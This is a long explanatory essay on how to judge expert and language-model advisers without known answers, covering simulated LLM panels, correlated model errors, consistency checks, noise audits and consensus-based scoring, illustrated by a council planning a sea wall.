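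The high correlations partly reflect easy distinctions. In one task set, the AI systems fixed between 25% and 90% of known flaws but detected no more than 12.5% of hidden ones, so a panel could score well just by knowing that detection is harder. Within a single type of task, the correlation on that set averaged 0.71. The panels also mostly had to fill gaps between known values. On the largest task set, they did worst when the hidden system outperformed every system they had seen, and a forecast of the sea in 2090 is more like that case.

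The panels clearly passed the evidence test. On two of the task sets, hiding the names of the AI systems and the tasks cut the correlations from 0.97 and 0.92 to below zero. The models had not simply memorised the answers. When Lorenz and Fritz asked them to recall the rates in the oldest task set without any context, the models' answers were off by 13 to 19 points.

### The ice sheets again

The replication closest to the council's problem repeats a 2019 study led by Jonathan Bamber, in which 22 specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea level. This appears to be the ice-sheet study whose expert weights depended heavily on the choice of seed questions, although reports of the panel's size differ. The specialists considered Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica separately, under two warming scenarios and for four dates from 2050 to 2300. For each combination,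 they gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for snow accumulation, meltwater runoff and ice discharge into the sea.

Lorenz and Fritz put the same questions to five glaciology personas over two rounds. They compared the results with 14 usable sets of human answers, drawn five at a time to match the panel size, and weighted every expert equally. The exercise cost about $17 with GPT-5.1 and $74 with Opus 4.1.

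In the higher-warming scenario, the human panel's median estimate was that the ice sheets would raise sea level by 120 millimetres by 2050. Both model panels' medians were about 65 millimetres. For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was about 1.2 metres, still roughly half the human panel's, while Opus 4.1's was 2.6 times GPT-5.1's and much closer to the human panel's. All three panels gave wider ranges for later dates and more warming, and the ranges extended further above the median than below it.

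Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the models track the human medians for near dates and diverge from them for distant ones. That is true when the gap is measured in centimetres, but as a proportion it is already large in 2050. The 2050 gap of 5.5 centimetres matters little for a wall that must last until then. By 2300 the two models differ by nearly two metres.

Nobody knows which panel is right. The comparison could hardly have counted against the models, because disagreement was not treated as disqualifying, even though agreement would have been taken as corroboration. Agreement would have been weak evidence anyway, because the Bamber study was public before either model's training ended and may have been in their training data. The models evidently did not just repeat its figures, or their estimates would have been closer to the study's.

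Lorenz and Fritz then reran GPT-5.1's panel with observations made after 2018. These showed that the ice sheets had added only 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres more to sea level than the earlier trend implied, a difference smaller than the errors. GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. On the path with more warming, its estimate for 2300 dropped from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. A downward revision is reasonable, but this one took 24 centimetres off the forecast on the basis of a few years of measurements, which reveal little about whether an ice sheet will start to collapse after 2050. Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that the size of the change was right, and the evidence test covers only its direction.

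### Small gaps multiply

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) compared a human panel with language-model personas on estimates used in a larger calculation. Nine security experts followed the IDEA procedure to estimate how AI help would change each part of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Five personas played by Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated the same changes in a single round, because early trials had shown little benefit from a second.

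For probabilities, the simulated estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, they were often lower, by as much as 70%. Expected damage is

number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per attack,

so errors in the parts multiply. If a panel matched the human experts on the chance of success but put each of the three other parts 50% lower, its total would be 0.5³, or one-eighth, of theirs. In the actual study, the human experts estimated much larger increases in total risk than the personas did, in places by more than a factor of ten. A sea wall has the same structure if the council multiplies the chance of a flood by the number of houses flooded and the damage to each.

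The personas' estimates also varied less than the human experts' did. Murray and colleagues say this could be genuine agreement, or it could mean that the personas were less diverse than the people.

They also found that, for some parts of the attack, the model's risk estimate sometimes fell when the AI's ability rose. This should never have happened, because they had described each level of ability by the hardest task the AI could complete and had told the model that the AI could complete every easier task too. The model may have responded to how relevant each task seemed, or the researchers may have ranked the tasks wrongly. The human experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have prompted them to give steadily rising estimates. They also made mistakes. One apparently ignored the starting value and gave a figure a third as large, and another gave the same answer at every level.

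### Five personas are not five experts

Lorenz and Fritz repeated this ransomware study with their own panels, and one question shows how simulated experts can share an error. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. The question asked for the average ransom with AI help but did not make clear whether to include victims who pay nothing. The human experts started from $550,000, as the organisers intended. In both the GPT-5.1 and the Opus 4.1 panels, four of the five personas started from 30% of that, or $165,000.

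Feedback made the Opus panel worse. The facilitator noted in the summary that one expert's estimate was notably higher, and the only persona that had read the question as intended cut its figure from $575,000 to $275,000 because it was an outlier. Its counterpart in the GPT-5.1 panel kept its figure and correctly guessed why the others were lower. Lorenz and Fritz noticed the misreading only because they had human answers to compare. It was visible in Opus's longer reasoning traces but not in its stated reasons, so checking whether those reasons sounded sensible would not have been enough. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every persona started near $550,000.

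The choice of persona changed the estimates less than the choice of model did. In the first round, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models shrank only to 4.4. In a related study of malware, replacing five specialist personas with five copies of a generic superforecaster persona moved the panels' estimates by 2 to 3 points, while two human panels had differed from each other by 16.6.

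The cost of shared errors can be calculated. Suppose each of N estimates has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. If the errors average zero over many questions, the variance of the average's error is

σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N.

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance of the average falls to σ²/N. If the errors are positively correlated, the variance can't fall below ρσ², however many estimates the analyst adds. N correlated estimates reduce the variance as much as N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent ones would. Calleo makes the same adjustment for related seed questions.

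Suppose each adviser's estimate of the sea level in 2090 has a standard error of 30 centimetres.

| Correlation between errors | Standard error of the average of 5 | Standard error of the average of 30 | Independent estimates that 30 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.4 cm | 5.5 cm | 30 |
| 0.6 | 24.7 cm | 23.5 cm | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 28.8 cm | 28.5 cm | 1.1 |

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured values close to those in the last two rows. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to questions that call for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Across the questions, errors correlated at 0.906 between two answers from the same model and at 0.591 between answers from different models. A model's repeated answers to one question scattered independently around its own wrong value, so averaging thirty of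 them typically reduced the error by only 1.7%. If the answers had scattered around the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

Discussion did not help much either. When five copies of a model read one another's answers and revised their own, their disagreement fell by 93%, but the error they shared did not change. Models that revised without seeing other models' answers improved about as much. A council that treated close final answers as a sign of certainty would therefore be misled. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested only small open models with extended reasoning switched off, so the correlations could differ for leading models.

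Personas can make models disagree without making their errors independent. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) gave models personas built from real people's survey answers and had them discuss public policy. The personas raised the initial diversity of views from about 7.5 to 27.7 on the study's scale, above the 18.8 for human groups. But discussion brought the human groups closer together mainly on which policies they preferred, while the simulated groups converged only on the considerations behind those policies.

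Human experts share errors too, but none of these studies measured how strongly those errors correlate on the same questions, so the size of the human panel's advantage is unknown.

### Several models, weighted by their records

Using models from different developers should help, but probably less than it appears to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were highly correlated even between models from different companies, and more so between more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting was not a reliable way to pick out the right answer.

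Seed questions offer a way to give better models more say. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, adapted Cooke's idea to multiple-choice tests of knowledge. Each model gave a probability to every option, and its weight in a subject was proportional to

exp(average logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer),

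which is the geometric mean of those probabilities. A model that typically gave the right answer 80% would get twice the weight of one that gave it 40%. Unlike Cooke's original weights, these come from a proper score, so they don't reward deliberate mistakes.

With three strong models, the weighted panel beat the best single model by only about 0.3 percentage points on each of two tests. Weighting mattered more for a mixed panel of seven. On the harder test, that panel answered 83.8% of questions correctly with equal averaging and 87.8% with weighting, while the best single model scored 88.0%. On the easier test, the weighted panel scored 94.3% and the best single model 93.5%. The researchers also tested a panel of three real models and five artificial experts that were confidently wrong about economics but reliable on other subjects. This panel answered 67% of the economics questions correctly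 with equal averaging and 89% with weighting.

So the method helps mainly by protecting against bad advisers. It needs enough seed questions in each subject. With five per subject, the mixed panel's accuracy on the harder test was 85.9%, slightly below the 86.5% from giving each model one weight for all subjects. With fifty, it reached 87.4%. Zheng and Zhang tested the weights on questions much like the seeds, with answers already known, so the results don't show whether the weights would work for predicting sea level in 2090.

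A good individual record also doesn't show whether a model repeats the others' errors. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models without search access for probabilities on 94 prediction-market questions that resolved after the models' training data ended. Their plain average had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. A formula that weighted the models' answers, fitted to 160 earlier questions, scored 0.241. It tended to give the largest weights, positive or negative, to models whose errors differed from the rest rather than to the most accurate ones. It beat the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions, but by large margins on some. To fit such a formula, the council would need many resolved questions like the one it cares about.

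### A challenger beside the experts

The case for using models is stronger if they assist the panel rather than serve as members. Organisers can test their questions on a simulated panel before any expert spends time on them, and a split like the one over ransoms would show that the wording needs work. Experts can also check their own views against the models' estimates. If two models' estimates of sea-level rise from ice by 2050 were about half as high, the council's glaciologist would have to say which process the models had underestimated, or reconsider. And because a simulated panel is so easy to rerun, an analyst can remove one piece of evidence at a time to see which pieces the estimate depends on.

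The experts should give their private estimates before the facilitator shows them the models' figures and reasons, because an expert who sees a model's figure first may anchor on it. Murray and colleagues did the reverse for most of their work. They used personas to produce estimates for nine attack scenarios, then had one security expert check them for implausible values. This made it feasible to produce thousands of estimates, but a reviewer who starts from the model's number may let a moderately wrong one pass.

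The models' figures should also stay out of the average, because weighting five engineers and five personas equally would give one model half the total weight. Lorenz and Fritz advise judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round estimates and by disagreement between different models, because feedback narrows the final spread. None of these studies tested whether human experts become more accurate when they respond to a simulated panel.

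## What does an adviser's consistency reveal when no answer is known?

Consistency tests can show that some of an adviser's answers are wrong, but not that any are right. An eloquent astrologer could pass them and still be wrong. The advantage of these tests is that the council can run them now, on a single adviser, even for a question about 2090.

### Telling cases apart and repeating oneself

In 2003 the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a measure of expertise that needs no answer key. A good judge, they argued, gives different answers to different cases and similar answers when the same case comes up again. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS, is

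discrimination / inconsistency.

It also carries the name of the statistician William Cochran, who had earlier proposed a similar ratio for another purpose.

Suppose three advisers rate the flood risk of three streets from 0 to 100, and rate them again a month later.

| Adviser | Harbour Street | Mill Lane | Church Hill | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 70, 80 | 45, 55 | 20, 30 | 25 |
| Consultant | 50, 60 | 45, 55 | 40, 50 | 1 |
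| Surveyor | 24, 26 | 74, 76 | 49, 51 | 625 |

For k cases with r ratings each, discrimination is r/(k − 1) times the sum of the squared differences between each case's average and the overall average. The engineer's averages are 75, 50 and 25, so discrimination is 2/2 × (25² + 0² + 25²) = 1,250. Inconsistency is the sum of the squared differences between each rating and its case's average, divided by k(r − 1). All six of the engineer's ratings are 5 points from their street's average, so inconsistency is 6 × 5²/3 = 50, and the engineer's score is 1,250/50 = 25. The consultant is just as inconsistent but hardly distinguishes the streets, and scores 1, about what random answers would score over many cases.

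Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, tested the CWS index on tasks with known answers. Twenty students did mental addition and multiplication under time pressure, seeing every problem twice. Twelve experienced golfers putted repeatedly towards a target from nine places. The researchers ranked each group by accuracy and by CWS. The two rankings correlated at 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for putting, even though the golfers' index used only how far the ball rolled, not where the target was. With so few people, the true correlation could be close to zero for arithmetic and anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9 for putting.

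The golfers' closeness to the group's average putt correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.89). That measure works when the group is competent, but an adviser who shared a panel's mistake would also score well on it. Weiss and colleagues also cite research on simulated air traffic control, in which scores fell as the number of aircraft rose. The scores also kept improving with training after cruder measures, such as the number of accidents, had levelled off.

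The main objection to the index is that an adviser can score highly by consistently judging the wrong thing. The surveyor in the table rated the streets very consistently by the age of their houses, which has no bearing on whether they flood, and scored 25 times as high as the engineer. Weiss and colleagues accept this objection and regard a high score as necessary for good judgment but not sufficient. They want someone who knows the field to choose what to measure. In the air traffic research, the right measure eventually turned out to be the time an aircraft took to cross a controller's sector.

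Following that advice would not expose the surveyor, who gave the right kind of rating for the wrong reason. To do that, the council could describe two streets that differ only in the age of their houses and check whether the surveyor rates them differently. Even then, the index would not detect a constant error, like that of the tide gauge bolted too low.

### Noise audits

In a noise audit, an organisation gives several people the same cases, has them work separately, and measures how far their answers differ. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman recommends an audit wherever people do interchangeable work, as emergency doctors and federal judges do. He adds that nobody can identify noise in a single judgment, only in the statistics of many. The organisation doesn't need to know the right answers to run an audit. As Kahneman's co-author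 Olivier Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly, if two doctors give different diagnoses, at least one of them must be wrong.

The differences can be much larger than managers expect. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites an audit of an insurance company whose executives expected two underwriters' premiums for the same case to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% of the two premiums' average, equivalent to one underwriter setting £7,250 and the other £12,750. For claims adjusters, the median difference was 43%. In a study of criminal sentencing described in Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by about three and a half years.

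Only unwanted variation counts as noise. Physicians grading answers for HealthBench, a test of medical advice from language models, may disagree because they make different assumptions about the patient.

strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* lists three components of noise. Level noise is a difference between people's averages, as when one judge gives longer sentences than another across all robberies. Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases. One engineer might worry more than a colleague about streets by the river and less about streets by the sea. Occasion noise is variation within one person, such as a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days. If the components are independent, their variances add up:

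variance of judgments of one case = level² + pattern² + occasion².

Suppose the standard deviations are 6, 8 and 5 points. A single rating then has a standard deviation of √125, or 11.2 points. Averaging nine ratings by one engineer reduces only the occasion noise, which lowers the total to 10.1. Averaging one rating from each of nine engineers reduces all three components, which lowers the total to 3.7. The CWS index counts only occasion noise as inconsistency, so every member of a panel could score well even if the members disagreed badly with one another.

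Language models differ from one another in the same ways. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) compared four models' judgments of what an automatic checker could verify, using a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Pairs of models scored 0.92 to 0.99 where the answer was clear, but 0.20 to 0.50 on regulatory text. Much of the disagreement was pattern noise. No model was always the most cautious, so a user couldn't guarantee the strictest judgment by picking one model. The paper compares this with psychiatry, where clinicians adopted explicit rules and structured interviews to make their diagnoses agree. In trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, agreement was still between 0.20 and 0.39 for six diagnoses and below 0.20 for three.

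### Asking the same question twice

A person who has just said 30% will probably remember it and say 30% again, which hides some of the occasion noise. *Decision System Engineering* estimates that occasion noise makes up at least 20% of a person's own error when the guesses are made back to back, and at least 49% when they are three weeks apart, probably because memory fades. An analyst can therefore wait before asking again, or mix the repeated questions into a long list of similar cases. But during a wait, the person may read a new study and have a good reason to change the answer.

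A language model can be asked the same question afresh in a new conversation, as long as the system carries over no memory of the last one. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) asked models six times to forecast whether cancer drug trials would be completed. For every model, the median trial's forecast had a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points between runs. But in 21% of the trials, forecasts from DeepSeek's model jumped between 0% and 100%. An analyst who asked it only once, or looked only at the median, would have missed this.

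Stable forecasts were not necessarily unbiased. The models' average forecasts ranged from 66% to 71%, but 75% of the trials were completed.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly is also a weak test if the operator turns down the randomness in its choice of words. The model may then give almost identical answers every time, and its CWS index can become very large even though its judgment hasn't improved. Rewording the question, or asking a different one whose answer is logically tied to the first, gives a test that is harder to pass by repetition alone.

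### Questions whose answers must fit together

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed checking a model's answers for contradictions when the model may be better than any person available to mark its work. They tested judgements of chess positions, forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and legal decisions such as whether to grant bail, and found clear contradictions in all three. Contradictions were rare in ordinary chess positions, but a deliberate search for positions that would produce them found many more.

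Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the forecasting part to ten checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Here P(A) is the probability the adviser gives to event A.

| Check | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) is the same in different words |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) |
| And | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B), and no lower than P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
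| Or | P(A or B) is no lower than P(A) or P(B), and no higher than their sum |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| Chained conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) |

Suppose an adviser gives a 20% chance of a severe storm this winter, a 50% chance that the sea will top the wall if the storm comes, and a 20% chance that both will happen. The first two figures imply a 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, chance of both, so the three cannot all be right. The council can run the same check on forecasts about the collapse of an ice sheet and the sea level in 2090.

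### Putting a price on a contradiction

Advisers' answers will rarely fit together exactly, so the council needs to know how bad a contradiction is. One way to measure this is to treat the probabilities as prices. Suppose an adviser gives a 50% chance that the harbour will flood and a 60% chance that it won't. Acting on those figures, the adviser would pay 50p for a ticket worth £1 if it floods and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. Anyone could sell the adviser both tickets for £1.10 and pay out only £1 whether or not it floods, leaving the adviser with a certain loss of 10p.

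Philosophers call such a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is immune to Dutch books if and only if the probabilities all fit a single probability distribution. If no possible combination of bets against a set of answers guarantees a loss, the answers have therefore passed every test of coherence that anyone could apply to them. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes de Finetti's theorem as a basis for testing AI systems.

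If prices were fixed, a trader could make unlimited money from a tiny inconsistency by repeating the same bet. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market in which each trade moves the price. A trader who moves the probability of the outcome that occurs from p to p′ earns ln(p′/p), so the profit equals the improvement in the logarithmic score. The arbitrage measure is the largest profit the trader can guarantee whatever the outcome.

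For the negation check, let a be the adviser's probability of a flood and b the probability of no flood. The trader replaces them with two probabilities that add up to 1, chosen so that the profit is the same either way. That profit is

−2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)].

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, the trader moves the probabilities to about 45% and 55% and earns about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the measure reaches 0.01. The pair 0.5 and 0.51 scores only about 0.0001, so small random variations pass. The sum of 0.01 and 0.89 is also 10 percentage points away from 100%, but that pair scores 0.057 because the logarithmic score is more sensitive to errors about very unlikely events.

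The corrected pair also has a better (lower) total Brier score whether or not the harbour floods. If it floods, 50% and 60% total 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61, while 45% and 55% total 0.605. If it doesn't, the totals are 0.41 and 0.405. So the contradiction proves that the adviser could have done better, but the guaranteed improvement is tiny and applies only to the two answers together. The true chance of a flood might have been 50%, in which case the correction would have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

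### Do consistent models forecast better?

Paleka and colleagues took 242 questions from forecasting sites and generated 1,000 more from news articles. All had resolved in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. A language model wrote the linked questions, giving 500 sets for each check. Eight models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, then answered every question separately, except that o1-preview was given a shorter test because of its cost.

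The researchers compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score on the original questions. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check, by the arbitrage measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
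| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional checks were the best guide to accuracy, perhaps partly because they are hard to pass without thinking. A forecaster who always answers 50% passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks, but fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

The 0.92 correlation should be treated with some caution because it is the highest of 40, calculated across two measures of inconsistency, and each rests on no more than 15 combinations of model and prompt. Strong models also tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so consistency may not be the cause of accuracy. Even so, all ten checks together predicted accuracy better than the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam, which had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores. A council choosing between unfamiliar models could reasonably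 treat a poor result on the conditional checks as a warning. It is unknown whether the relationship holds for forecasts decades ahead.

### Repairing the answers

Paleka and colleagues tested whether making GPT-4o-mini's forecasts more consistent would also make them more accurate, and saw no reliable gain. Their program asked the model a question and its negation, moved the two answers to the trader's consistent prices, and repeated the process up to four times. The average violation on the negation check fell from 0.036 to 0.004. But the violation on the conditional check, which the program had not tried to fix, rose from 0.062 to 0.131, and the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. Repairs based on other checks left the Brier score between 0.171 and 0.202.

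This does not contradict the guarantee about total scores, because the researchers scored only the original questions. If a model answers the negated question less well than the original, combining the two answers can make the original one worse.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, repeated the attempt with a newer system, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with web search, on 1,587 ForecastBench questions. The system was still inconsistent. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but the total was off by about 22 percentage points on average. For sets of several outcomes, exactly one of which had to happen, the total was off by 47 points. Both figures are root-mean-square averages, which give large misses extra weight.

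| Method | Change in Brier score | Consistency afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Make the smallest changes that remove every contradiction | 2.8% better | Complete |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to reconcile its own answers | 4.0% worse | Complete |
| Average ten runs of each question | 6.6% better | Partial |
| Train a second model to reconcile the answers | 9.3% better | Nearly complete |
| Train it without rewarding consistency | 9.7% better | Partial |

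The last two rows are the most informative. The second model was given GPT-5.1's reasons for all the linked forecasts and was trained on the outcomes of past questions. Dropping the reward for consistency made no significant difference to its accuracy, but hiding the reasons cut the improvement to 2.7%. So most of the gain came from weighing the evidence behind the answers, and consistency itself added little.

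The averaging result also helps explain where the contradictions come from. If the runs are independent, averaging ten of them removes 90% of the squared error from run-to-run noise and none of the rest. Averaging removed 76% of the squared error for an event and its opposite, which implies that noise caused about 85% of it. It removed only 21% for the sets of several outcomes, which implies that noise caused about a quarter of the error there. GPT-5.1 therefore had a stable tendency to give such sets the wrong total.

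Learning from outcomes can reduce some contradictions while increasing others. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a small model became more accurate after training on 52,000 questions drawn from the news. Its violations fell by 15% across the ten checks on the arbitrage measure, and by 75% on the "and" check, but rose by 46% on the negation check.

Measured consistency also depends on how the question is asked. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the negation violations of Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0.293 when the researchers read the probability from the model's first word and 0.122 when the model stated a probability. By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent consistency for most of the models it tested. It compared outcomes of the same event, and a model given the alternatives together can make their probabilities add up. The models that Paleka and Yuan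 tested were given each question separately.

### Can people take the same tests?

The rules of probability apply equally to people, but it is hard to test people on equal terms, most obviously because the tests are so long. One set of each of the ten checks needs 30 forecasts, and most of Paleka's models completed 500 sets per check, or about 15,000 forecasts. At two minutes per forecast, an engineer would need 500 hours. Andrews also observes that the number of combinations limits such tests on people.

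A subtler problem is that people remember their earlier answers. An engineer who has put the chance of a flood at 30% will later put the chance of no flood at 70% to match, but a model asked the two questions in separate conversations can't refer to its first answer. The engineer would therefore look more coherent than the model, even if their underlying judgment were no better.

The council could remove this difference by giving both advisers all the linked questions on one sheet. That matches how they would normally prepare a report, but it mostly tests whether they check their arithmetic. The council could instead ask each question separately, several weeks apart for the engineer and in a new conversation for the model. This better tests whether each adviser has a stable view, provided both work from the same dated briefing, so that a change due to new evidence isn't mistaken for inconsistency.

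With a large panel, an analyst could ask half the engineers how likely a flood is and the other half how likely it is that there will be no flood. If the two halves' average probabilities add up to well over 100%, the wording has probably influenced the answers. Nobody has to answer twice, but the test can't show whether any one engineer is consistent. When a language model simulates a panel, Andrews suggests keeping it in one role for each batch of questions, because it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree. A contradiction between the simulated glacier specialist and the simulated computer modeller is therefore the kind of disagreement the panel is supposed to produce.

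The forecasting studies described here tested only models, so they cannot show whether people or models contradict themselves more. Andrews cites a comparison on a different task, in which GPT-3.5 divided a budget between two goods at varying prices. Its choices fit a fixed set of preferences almost perfectly, and better than those of human subjects in similar experiments. But GPT-3.5 also contradicted itself in Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr's forecasting tests, so an adviser's consistency on one task is a poor guide to its consistency on another.

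## Can advisers be scored against one another's answers?

A council that doesn't know the correct answers can ask several advisers the same questions and score each adviser against the others. These scores can reveal careless or dishonest advisers, and some scoring methods can even identify when a minority is right. The methods fail when many advisers make the same mistake, as language models often do.

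### Agreement with the majority

The simplest score is the share of the other advisers who gave the same answer. Suppose a town council asks five engineers whether the sea could flood the town without coming over the sea wall. Four say no. The fifth has read the plans of the storm drains and correctly says yes. Each of the four agrees with three of the other four and scores 75%, while the fifth scores zero. If the council awarded contracts on this score, the fifth engineer would have a better chance of winning one by answering no.

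A majority can also do worse than its members. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked art professionals to guess the price range of twentieth-century works. For a work worth $100,000, a typical professional had a 30% chance of putting it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. All the professionals knew that expensive works are rare, and in a vote that shared knowledge is counted once for every voter.

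### Estimating accuracy and answers together

A better method would give more weight to better advisers, but finding them seems to require the answers. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to estimate both from the pattern of agreement, an approach now called consensus theory. It assumes that each adviser knows the answer to a share D of the questions and guesses at random among L options on the rest. Two advisers always match when both know the answer, and otherwise match with probability 1/L. They should therefore match with probability

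D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L.

An analyst can use how often two advisers match to calculate D₁D₂, where D is the share of answers an adviser knows. On yes-or-no questions, this product is twice the matching rate minus 1. Three advisers give three products, which are enough to find each D. Suppose an engineer matches a surveyor on 86% of questions and a consultant on 72.5%, and the surveyor and consultant match on 70%. The products are 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. The engineer's D² is then 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.81, so the engineer knows 90% of the answers and, with lucky guesses, gets 95% right. The surveyor knows 80% and the consultant 50%. The analyst then uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable answer to each question, giving the engineer the most weight.

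Romney and colleagues report good results with as few as four people on familiar subjects. But they were studying culture, such as how people in Guatemala classify diseases, where the right answer is the one the group shares. Consensus doesn't determine the right answer to a factual question, such as one about sea level. *Assessing rater performance without a 'gold standard' using consensus theory* (1997) tested the method on a factual question by comparing its diagnoses of elbow X-rays with follow-up findings. The results, together with those from 1,200 simulated data sets, suggested that the method works well when the raters are highly competent.

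The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene had published a more flexible model in 1979. It gives each rater a table of error rates, so it can represent an engineer who often raises false alarms but never misses a flood. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, describe the procedure. The computer starts with a guess at the error rates and calculates how probable each answer is. It uses those probabilities to improve the error rates, and repeats the two steps until the results settle. The probability that k is the right answer is proportional to

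P(k) × P(first rater's answer if k is right) × P(second rater's answer if k is right) × …

Multiplying in this way is valid only if the raters' errors are independent given the truth. Consensus theory makes the same assumption, and a small example shows what happens when it fails. Suppose the engineer is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, and two language models are each right on 75%. The models are near-copies and match each other 95% of the time. Each matches the engineer 72.5% of the time. The products are then 0.45, 0.45 and 0.90, and consensus theory gives these estimates:

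| Adviser | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 95% | 74% |
| Model A | 75% | 97% |
| Model B | 75% | 97% |

When both models contradict the engineer, the method gives odds of about 500 to 1 that the models are right, but the true odds are about 6 to 1 in favour of the engineer.

Knowing each adviser's real accuracy is not always enough to identify the right answer. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructed a case in which a method has the correct accuracy for every judge but still picks the wrong label because it treats their votes as independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used Dawid and Skene's model to estimate a ceiling on how often two models would agree on a false claim, and some pairs exceeded it.

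Some known answers can give the scoring procedure a sensible starting point. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined labels from two language models and set their starting error rates from 400 human labels. But when both models make the same mistake, the procedure still counts it as two pieces of evidence.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

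A panel can reveal that its majority is wrong if members also predict how the others will answer. Prelec and colleagues asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg, and people who know this tend to realise that many others don't.

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the rule with an example. Suppose 80% of people say yes and expect 95% of the group to agree with them, while the other 20% say no and expect 80% of the group to say yes. The average prediction for yes is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%, which leaves 8% for no. Since 20% said no, more than the predicted 8%, that answer is "surprisingly popular" and the rule selects it.

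Asking people how confident they are is not enough to identify the correct answer. Prelec and colleagues prove this with two imaginary panels of perfectly rational people. One panel is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't), and the other whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is).

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
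| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the share who say yes | 81% | 42% |
| Right answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence are the same for both questions, so no formula that uses only those figures can get both right, but people's predictions of the vote differ. In this model, people know how many would say yes if the statement were true and how many would if it were false, but not which is the case. Their predictions fall between the two figures, so the right answer always gets more votes than they predict.

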